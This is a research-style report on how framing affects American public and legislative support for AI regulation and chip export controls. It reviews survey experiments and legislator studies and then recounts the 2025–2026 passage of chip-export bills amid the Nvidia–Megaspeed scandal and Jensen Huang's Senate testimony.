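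The AI Policy Institute's questions about chips were more one-sided. In its *Crosstabs AIPI National Export Controls* (2026), the question on the Chip Security Act says that exporters would have to "add checks and report signs" that chips were going to banned countries or users. It doesn't mention location tracking, the cost to chipmakers or the fear of a back door. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 60% supported the act and 15% opposed it. The MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, had 63% support and 14% opposition. Most people supported the bills when given the sponsors' description, but these figures don't show how many still would after hearing Nvidia's.

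Seeing China as a rival doesn't always lead people to reject trade with it. American Compass (2026), a think tank with its own plan for chip export controls, worked with the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,000 Americans. Respondents tended to see China as a rival or adversary, but 59% thought that opening and integrating the two countries' markets had been mostly positive.

### Messages about an arms race

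The experiment closest to the race frame is several years old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published it in 2019, and describe it in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They first told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more, and the rest read one of three short news articles:

- a national security official saying that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
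- Elon Musk warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One supported more investment in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The other supported working with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if America had to give up some advantages.

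Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Zhang and Dafoe don't convert this figure into points on the answer scale. The call to stay ahead of China changed little.

The experiment couldn't measure the effect of telling people that a race was beginning, because everyone, including those who saw no article, had already read this. It tested only what further arguments added, so it doesn't show that the race frame fails. The Musk and Hawking articles also differed in both speaker and appeal, which makes it hard to say why one worked and the other didn't.

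Zhang and Dafoe found almost no correlation (−0.05) between wanting more military AI and wanting cooperation with China. People who read the Musk article were more inclined to treat the two as alternatives, so part of its effect may have been to make them notice a conflict they had missed.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the critics' claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. It reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*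 so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, about the same as one reader in four moving up a full point. People still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, even if they had just read the catastrophe headlines.

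The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. In the second study, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but after adjustment the result just missed the 5% threshold (p = 0.051). The third study found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Its reported p-value implies a true effect roughly between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second study looks unlikely.

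A large distraction effect on individual readers is therefore doubtful. But the critics are often talking about institutions, which have limited money and staff. A minister can worry about both dangers and still fund only one programme. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Britain's decision to leave bias out of its renamed institute's work is closer to what those critics fear, although the government assigned bias to other programmes.

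### Articles about benefits and risks

In May 2024, other researchers tested whether longer messages affect support for regulation. About 3,000 American adults read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read one of similar length on how AI would damage them. The table shows how much each article changed the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read only the definition.

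| Opinion | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |

The article on risks had more effect than the one on benefits, and both changed beliefs about AI more than they changed views on regulation. People who read about the benefits wanted regulation about as much as before, so talk of "AI opportunity" may not reduce demand for rules. These readers may have thought that a useful technology also needs rules.

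These effects may be partly due to the method. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so impatient people were removed only from the other two groups. If impatient people think differently about AI, the comparison is no longer fully random. Each article also made several arguments at once, so nobody can tell which one persuaded people. Earlier researchers who used single sentences found much smaller effects. Support for AI development was 58% with no message, 59% after a positive one and 55% after a negative one.

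Messages about AI can change support for regulation, and their effects can depend on the reader. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

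### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals that combine several features at random. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature matters by comparing how often people choose proposals with and without it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Their proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war varied in three ways:

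- the aim was either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
- either governments or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, about four times the effect of either other feature. That figure understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of the pairs. This implies that people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time when the aims differed.

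Americans preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance. Left–right ideology made little difference to people's choices.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, fits public preferences worst. That may be right, but their respondents didn't have to accept higher prices or a smaller lead over China in exchange for safety. The wording may also have raised support for safety a little, because "people's safety against AI harms" mentions both a beneficiary and a danger, while "technological innovation in AI" mentions no beneficiary. The researchers tried to correct for this by describing benefits and risks at similar length beforehand.

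People in this experiment were choosing between policies with different aims and authors, so it doesn't measure framing in the sense of describing one rule in two ways. The results show that a speaker who can convince people that a rule is about safety starts with an advantage, but they don't show how many people a speaker can convince.

### What advocates learn from message tests

Campaigners often want to know which argument to put in an advertisement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper is openly meant to mobilise the public against AI risks.

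Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction fell in between and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest people.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is an ineffective theme for engaging the public, but their method measures only the relative appeal of six themes. A message can rank last and still change someone's mind, or rank first because people already agree with it. The study had no control group that read nothing, so it couldn't detect a change of opinion. Hoes and Gilardi did include such a group, and their catastrophe headlines increased concern.

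The test also relied on people's guesses about what would make them sign a petition or contact a politician, and the foundation's own focus groups suggest treating those guesses with caution. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign that used the winning theme might therefore get wide agreement without leading many people to write to Congress.

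### Time, opposing arguments, parties and attention

Zhang and Dafoe, Hoes and Gilardi, and the mock-article researchers all measured opinions in the same survey that contained the message. Their results show what people thought soon after reading, but not whether they still thought it a week later. An effect that fades within days could matter just before an election but hardly at all during a two-year fight over a bill.

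People in these experiments also usually read only one side of the argument. In a real debate, someone who hears that chip tracking will stop smugglers may later hear that it creates a back door. The second message might cancel the first, or the person might go back to whichever side they already trusted. Researchers can't work out the combined effect by adding the effects of each message tested alone.

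Party loyalty could also change the results. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults and describes AI as not polarised. But there are already partisan differences that could widen. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats think it extremely or very important that America leads in AI, and Swartz found more opposition to regulation among Republicans. Neither the mock articles nor Hoes and Gilardi's headlines tested the effect of a message from a party leader.

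Experiments on American policy towards Taiwan suggest that the effect of framing depends on the type of policy. Presenting Taiwan as a Republican or a Democratic issue could affect support for diplomatic and military measures, while support for economic measures remained bipartisan. Chip controls are both a security measure and a limit on trade, so it's hard to guess which pattern they would follow.

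Most people don't think much about AI policy. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. This lack of attention probably makes opinions easier to change, because people have fewer firm views to defend. It also makes those changes less likely to affect policy, since legislators can safely ignore a majority that won't vote on the subject. Polls taken before the incidents and campaigns of 2026 may understate how much people think about it now.

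### No direct test of chip controls

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the description of an AI chip export control and measured the public's response. Zhang and Dafoe asked about military investment and cooperation, and the mock articles dealt with AI in general. The closest current project may be Kim's *When Do Citizens Support Industrial Policy?* at Ohio State University, which is about framing and support for the CHIPS Act. But that law subsidises chip factories in the United States, and people may prefer spending money at home to forbidding sales abroad.

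Some indirect evidence suggests that a security message would help supporters of export controls. Survey research in Britain found that consumers became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. That finding may not apply to American voters, though, and few people would notice a cost from Nvidia's lost sales in China.

A direct test would be easy to design. Four groups would read the same accurate summary of the Chip Security Act. One group would read nothing else, another would also read that the act helps catch smugglers, a third that it could give hackers a way into data centres, and the fourth would read both arguments. The researchers would ask participants whether they support the act straight away and again a month later.

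The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. If about 60% of people initially support the act, detecting a change of five percentage points with 80% probability takes roughly 1,500 people in each of four groups, or 6,000 in all. That is about six times as many as the AI Policy Institute surveyed for its poll on safety standards, and the study would need to start with even more to allow for people who don't return after a month.

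## Whether framing changes what legislators do

A message that wins over the public may not change any votes in a legislature. Before legislators vote for a bill, they have to notice the subject, decide what the problem is, settle on a remedy and judge whether it can pass. Researchers know most about the first step, because they can send emails at random and count tweets but can't assign how legislators vote.

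### Feasibility and legitimacy

Political feasibility is the chance that a proposal will win the votes and approvals it needs within a stated period. A critic who says that an audit rule will never get through the Senate is questioning its feasibility. Legitimacy is people's acceptance of a policy and its makers as rightful, which critics dispute when they say that California has no business writing rules for the whole country.

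President Trump needed only his own signature to issue his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) notes that David Sacks posted an appeal for "One Rulebook for AI" on 8 December, after Congress had twice declined to block such laws. Trump's supporters thought the order legitimate, but many people didn't, and critics such as EPIC deny that a president has this power.

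A Utah House committee unanimously backed HB 286, so its members evidently thought the state was entitled to regulate advanced AI, but the bill did not pass the Senate.

Claims about feasibility can be self-fulfilling. In the hearings that Leach studied, Blumenthal dismissed a pause in AI development as unrealistic. If enough legislators dismiss a proposal this way, it can't pass, even if most of them would have liked it to.

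Some ideas drop out much earlier. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. It uses a theory in which policy experts filter ideas by "technical feasibility" (roughly, whether a remedy would work) and "value acceptability" (whether it fits prevailing values). Many documents endorsed ethical AI in general, but the specific remedies they proposed were mostly traditional, such as research money, shared data and training. Privacy did better than inequality, perhaps because engineers could offer technical fixes for it. Officials also justified the ethical aim of trustworthy AI on economic grounds, as a way to get more consumers to use the technology.

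Value acceptability resembles legitimacy, but technical feasibility differs from political feasibility. Congress could easily pass a chip-tracking law that nobody knew how to carry out.

### Securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of international relations developed the idea in the 1990s. On their account, an audience also has to accept the claim. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a security issue, whether the threat is real or imaginary.

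People in the AI debate do talk about survival. Some warn that AI could destroy humanity, and others fear that the first country to build AGI will dominate permanently. Dario Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Beijing's complaint that Washington has "overstretched the concept of national security" amounts to an accusation of securitisation.

Most Americans tell pollsters that leading in AI is at least somewhat important, but that doesn't mean they think the country's survival depends on it. Officials who loosen chip controls don't seem to think it does.

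The measures themselves have mostly been ordinary. Companies apply for licences, lobby against rules they dislike and sometimes get those rules withdrawn, while Congress amends its chip bills in committee. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power took effect before the public could comment, but the Commerce Department had issued earlier chip controls the same way. The government's temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's finished models were closer to exceptional.

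American AI policy therefore meets only part of the definition. Its supporters use the language of survival to win ordinary political fights. A government that seized data centres, or banned large training runs by emergency decree, would fit it much better.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The best evidence on how American legislators respond to AI frames comes from an experiment that Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, each pairing one of three kinds of content with one of two frames.

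Some offices received a story, and others received factual information with a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. One frame stressed economic and international competition, and the other stressed ethics. The competition story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Every email also invited legislators to a webinar about AI.

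Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher among offices that received a story and 28% higher among those that received expert information. Schiff and Schiff report that the ethical and economic frames did equally well, regardless of party.

The percentages are relative, and neither the study's abstract nor the article that Schiff and Schiff wrote for general readers gives the control group's rate. The absolute increase depends on that rate. A 34% increase would mean 17 more offices in every thousand if 5% of control offices engaged, and 68 more if 20% did. The group sizes give a rough lower limit for the control rate. With about 2,400 offices in each group, a 28% increase would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at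 least 4% or 5% of control offices had engaged.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the race frame from that of the rest of the economic case for AI, because both appeared in the same half of the emails. Legislators who cared about China might have responded differently from those who cared about local jobs.

Most importantly, engagement with the emails doesn't show how a legislator would vote. The emails asked legislators to read something or attend a webinar, not to support a bill. A member might click on the story of Williams's arrest because she wants to ban facial recognition, or because the police in her district use it and she expects a dispute over it. The person who clicked may also have been an assistant rather than the legislator.

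Research on other subjects shows that getting legislators' attention can do little to change what they do. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect from the lobbyists' expertise. But according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer had earlier found that briefings on pending bills made state legislators more likely to co-sponsor them, and that their office mates followed. Legislators may trust a neutral briefing more than a lobbyist's, though differences between the bills could also explain the results.

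Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues found in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that narrative messages could lower state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An advocate who looked only at clicks might have judged those messages successful.

### Tweets from the public and Congress, 2017 to 2019

Legislators may also pick up frames from the public. Schiff tested this in a 2024 study that sorted AI policy debate into innovation, ethics and competition frames. The study compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI" to 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Software searched for keywords associated with each frame, and a text could count under more than one.

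To see whose attention moved first, Schiff used vector autoregression. "Autoregression" means predicting a series of numbers from its own past, and "vector" means doing this for several series together. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is:

Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + c₁Pₜ₋₁ + c₂Pₜ₋₂ + d₁Nₜ₋₁ + d₂Nₜ₋₂ + error

C, P and N are the weekly numbers of congressional tweets, public tweets and *New York Times* articles about AI, and t is the current week. The equation predicts this week's number of congressional tweets from all three numbers for the previous two weeks. Two similar equations predict the numbers of public tweets and newspaper articles.

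Suppose Congress has been tweeting more about AI every month. The b terms account for that trend. If the c terms still improve the prediction, the public's earlier tweets contain information about what Congress will do next. Researchers can then enter a sudden jump in public tweets into the equations and calculate what happens over the following weeks.

Schiff found that public attention predicted congressional attention to AI in general and accounted for about 9% or 10% of its variation. Congressional attention had no comparable effect on public attention. The table shows similar results from a simpler analysis of tweets from the same week. The third column shows how much Congress's tweets rose when the public's were one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average week and a busy one. The last column shows the probability that a link at least this strong would appear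 by chance if no link existed.

| Subject of the tweets | Share of Congress's AI tweets | Rise in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 100% | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 28% | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 28% | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 13% | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The rise of 22.4% amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress.

Schiff offers two explanations for the weak result on ethics. Members of Congress may listen to the public only when it says what they want to hear, or the public may care more about AI's economic promise than its ethical risks. The second explanation is plausible for this sample, because people who tweet "#AI" are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most. Only 5% of their tweets used the ethics frame, compared with 19% for innovation.

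The result for innovation is significant at the 5% level and the result for ethics isn't, but the p-values imply that the gap between 20.2% and 13.1% could easily be chance. Congress also averaged only about two ethics tweets a week, which is very little data. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the public had a special influence on ethics, but it is weak evidence that the public had no influence there.

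The ethics frame grew from almost none of Congress members' AI tweets at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members must have got much of their interest from sources other than the public, perhaps academics and campaign groups. Competition with China also grew, from almost nothing to about a quarter of Congress's AI tweets, again with little sign that the public led. This suggests that language treating AI as a security issue spread among politicians first.

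Schiff warns that none of these links proves causation, since outside events may have influenced both groups. Tweets, like clicks, are also only a sign of attention.

### What divides the parties

A frame can attract legislators' attention and still split them along party lines. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) looked for the causes of such splits in a survey of 129 state legislators and four cases of enacted AI regulation from 2019 to 2022.

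In the survey, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern when asked to choose between that and easy to address. But while 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

About 2% of the invited legislators took part, including only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, the margin of error on a difference between the parties is about 17 percentage points. The 29-point gap on regulation is therefore convincing, but the apparent agreement on risks could hide a moderate disagreement.

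Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger party division. One is the policy subsystem an issue belongs to, meaning the people, institutions and habits of argument around a subject such as insurance or criminal justice. The table shows how all four apply to Idaho's HB 118, a 2019 law on software that courts use to judge whether a defendant can safely be released before trial.

| Trigger | More likely to divide the parties | Less likely to | Idaho's HB 118 |
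|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Racial bias | Secrecy, loss of privacy | Supporters moved from bias to secrecy |
| Policy tool | Strict duties, larger government | Notice, consent, disclosure | The sponsor dropped proof of freedom from bias and kept public access |
| Stakeholders | Businesses against civil rights groups | Academics, industries that AI threatens | Bail insurers campaigned for the bill |
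| Policy subsystem | One where the parties already have fixed positions | A new or mixed one | Supporters presented it as a bill about government use of AI |

Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored HB 118, which began as a bill against racial bias. An opponent denied that the software discriminated. A lawyer for Idaho's criminal defence attorneys said the existing bail system was unfair to poor defendants and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" that would hold up reform.

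Chaney and his allies then argued instead that nobody outside the companies could see how the software weighed each factor, and that companies shouldn't be allowed to keep this from the public as a trade secret. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. That example had nothing to do with crime, and it interested legislators who had been hostile. The bill narrowly passed out of committee, but after Chaney amended it, both chambers passed it with support from both parties.

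The bail insurers had their own reason to support it, since they lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the software makes such releases easier. Republicans who would normally listen to companies that oppose regulation were hearing from companies that wanted it.

Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, which means pursuing a goal in whichever subsystem has the friendliest politics. In venue shopping, by contrast, advocates look for a friendlier institution, such as a court instead of a legislature. Chaney stayed in the same legislature but moved his bill from an argument about race and crime to one about government and technology.

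The new description alone may not have been enough to pass HB 118. Chaney also removed the duty to prove that the software was free of bias, so some legislators may have supported the final version because it required less. Wiener's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 in California is hard to interpret for the same reason. All four cases ended in laws, so they can't show how often party division stops a bill from passing.

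The Idaho case shows that subsystem shopping can narrow a bill. The supporters gained votes by giving up the part that dealt with discrimination. Advocates of AI audits might similarly win over Republicans by presenting audits as protection against Chinese spies, but end up with audits that check only a company's security. Chip controls are already close to the defence subsystem, where lawmakers from both parties are used to restricting trade with rivals.

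### From 2022 to 2026

Daniel Schiff worked on all three studies, and all of them use evidence from before ChatGPT's release. Their effect sizes probably don't apply to 2026. In the email experiment, legislators in states that hadn't yet passed AI laws were the most likely to engage. After the many state AI bills of 2025, few legislators are still that new to the subject. One more email or story is likely to matter less to people who have already heard from companies, campaigners and colleagues.

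Some attitudes also changed quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The table shows the share who thought the government should regulate AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
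| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT, but an email campaign is unlikely to have produced a shift that large. Officials could try the new technology themselves, which probably did more to narrow the gap than any description of it.

Hatz and colleagues found, as Jacobson and colleagues had, that the parties differed less over what AI would do than over what government should do about it. In both surveys, Democrats were more willing to regulate. This pattern seems to last, and the agreement is more persuasive because the surveys used different questions and covered different groups of officials. Even if a frame convinces a Republican legislator that AI is dangerous, she may therefore still oppose a strict law.

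It is harder to say whether the parties are moving further apart. Chinnu Parinandi, who has studied state legislators' votes on AI bills, told the Niskanen Center that both parties were "in on it" and described the differences between them as slight. But Jacobson and colleagues cite research by Parinandi and others that found that the parties were divided over consumer protection and that individual legislators' ideology played a growing role. Jacobson and colleagues also think agreement has become harder since 2022, because lobbyists are better organised and legislators have moved from disclosure to stricter duties. They cite Vance's speech in Paris as one sign of the change.

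The events of 2025 and 2026 fit that prediction only in part. Lori Trahan and her Republican co-author disagree about the policy tool, specifically how far the FRONTIER Act should limit the states. But only one senator voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and a Republican White House opposed HB 286, a Republican bill in Utah. Republicans have also disagreed among themselves about selling chips to China, so a legislator's party alone is a poor guide to which frame will work.

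## How the chip-export bills gained support in Congress, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Congress dropped a limit on chip sales to China from the annual defence bill (the NDAA). A year later congressional leaders agreed to put three export-control bills into the next NDAA. Supporters made a national security case in both years, so that case alone can't explain the different result. A scandal at Nvidia, an election and a change in the White House's approach came between the two decisions, and their dates help show which could have mattered.

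### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, but that year's main fight was over Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in a defence bill that it passed in October. *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2025) gives the vote as 77 to 20. Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the count doesn't show how many of them supported the GAIN AI Act.

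On 3 December 2025, a week before the House passed the final text, Jensen Huang met President Trump. He also met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, Fortune reported. The final bill left out the GAIN AI Act. Eastland writes that Nvidia led the lobbying against the act, with White House backing. Within weeks the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times.

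### Support before the scandal

Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House in December 2025. In January 2026 his Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, Kasanmascheff reports, and the full House passed the Remote Access Security Act. The MATCH Act followed later in 2026. By mid-July, lawmakers were moving to put the Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts into the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The first report linking Huang to a suspected Chinese agent came more than three months later.

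Passage of the bills was still not assured. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Kasanmascheff notes that it contained no comparable chip provisions, despite the lopsided committee vote in January.

Reports differ on whether the Senate's version already included the bills. In early November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* said that it included all three, but on 23 November Kasanmascheff still described a chip ban as a "proposed Senate amendment". In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the House had passed with one from a Senate committee. The GAIN AI Act had got further in 2025, when the full Senate passed the bill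 containing it, but it was later dropped.

Huang also kept his access to Republicans. In June 2026 he declined to testify at a public hearing on AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026). He later dined privately with Republican senators, which Elizabeth Warren criticised in a second statement.

### The Megaspeed affair

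Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg figure that Senator Chris Van Hollen cited. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped new shipments to the company in June 2025.

The Justice Department took over the case late that year. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that this happened after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents working on the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

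The affair became a national scandal days before the midterm elections. Most of the dates below come from Lau and colleagues' account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | The *New York Times* reports that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
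| 8 November | Jensen Huang acknowledges an affair with her, and Nvidia's board opens an investigation |
| 9 November | Sponsors of all three bills call for Congress to keep them in the defence bill |
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department issues its rule on rented computing power |
| 23 November | The board reinstates Huang after Trump and Vice President Vance press it to; the Commerce Department puts Megaspeed on its trade blacklist |
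| 1 December | House members question Huang in private for more than 11 hours |
| 3 December | Huang testifies in public before the Senate Banking Committee |

The central allegations remain unproven. China denies that Alice Huang is a spy, and Reuters could not reach her for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Global Times (2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November the Justice Department had reached no conclusion and the FBI was investigating.

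Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed she was an intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about chip smuggling but does not regard the company as a target, according to an unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

The relationship matters to policy because it overlapped with Huang's lobbying for looser controls, and because Megaspeed was a large customer under investigation. Senator Ruben Gallego pointed out at the hearing that spies try to influence people as well as gather information. But Huang had an obvious commercial reason to want Chinese sales, so his lobbying is weak evidence that anyone influenced him.

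### The defence bill in early December

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Eastland reports that he gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Her sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes to the bills and expected to release the full text within days.

Both chambers still have to pass the package, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Until they do, the length of the Overwatch Act's ban on sales of Blackwell-level chips is uncertain. Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban.

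### Loyalty, profit and security at the hearing

When Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, Scott said in his opening statement that "profit will never come before patriotism" (Hendrix, 2026). He asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk". Gallego, also a Democrat, told Huang, "You sold us out just to keep that stock market high" (Scripps News, *'You sold out your country'*).

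Other Republicans were just as hostile. Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling* reports that Pete Ricketts told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say." When Huang said it was hard to know his customers' customers, Dave McCormick asked, "Were you even trying?" Thom Tillis was gentler and spent half his time praising Huang, but he also pushed for a subpoena in case Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick failed to appear at a later hearing. The committee approved the subpoena without audible dissent.

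Scott and Warren agreed that advanced chips in China were a problem, that a company had wrongly put profit first, and that the flow of chips should be stopped. They disagreed about the cause. Warren also blamed the Trump administration, which she accused of corruption, while Scott didn't mention Trump in his opening statement. Warren also separated chips from the rest of AI policy, saying that people could oppose arming the Chinese military "no matter your view of AI regulation generally". That made it easier for Republicans who dislike safety rules to agree with her.

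Huang conceded the main factual point when he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A year earlier he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He now said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together.

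Huang said of Megaspeed that Nvidia had compared the chips it found on site visits with those it had shipped, and had found no evidence of diversion. But he told Van Hollen that Nvidia was learning about some of Megaspeed's affiliates from the press, so it could hardly have checked them all. The edited exchange is in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*.

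Huang also denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. That may not be a complete defence, because export law, as The Business Times notes, treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Investigators will therefore want to know what Nvidia chose not to ask. Mast accused Huang of such avoidance when he said that Huang had shown "a willful blindness".

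### The market-share argument, a year apart

In 2025, Huang argued publicly that American strength depended on selling abroad. That May, he told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position". Gallego read the remark back to him in the third hour of the hearing. In December, on the day he met Trump and the Republican senators, Huang also spoke at CSIS, a Washington think tank, at an event called *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*.

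Exactly a year later, Huang made much the same argument to the Banking Committee. He told Senator Katie Britt that cutting ties with China would "immediately concede 40-50-60% of the world to China", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). Scott had already said that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner, but that it was "not simply about market share".

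Huang also deferred to the government, saying that it sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to "comply fully". He said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He also said the most advanced chips should go to American companies first, which was the principle behind the GAIN AI Act. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, which Huang had called "detrimental" to the United States, and asked whether Huang now supported it. Huang said he didn't recall the remark or know the bill's details.

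Van Hollen then asked why Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed while American companies wanted more of them. Huang answered that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. His answer explains why Nvidia has foreign customers, but not who should wait when there aren't enough chips.

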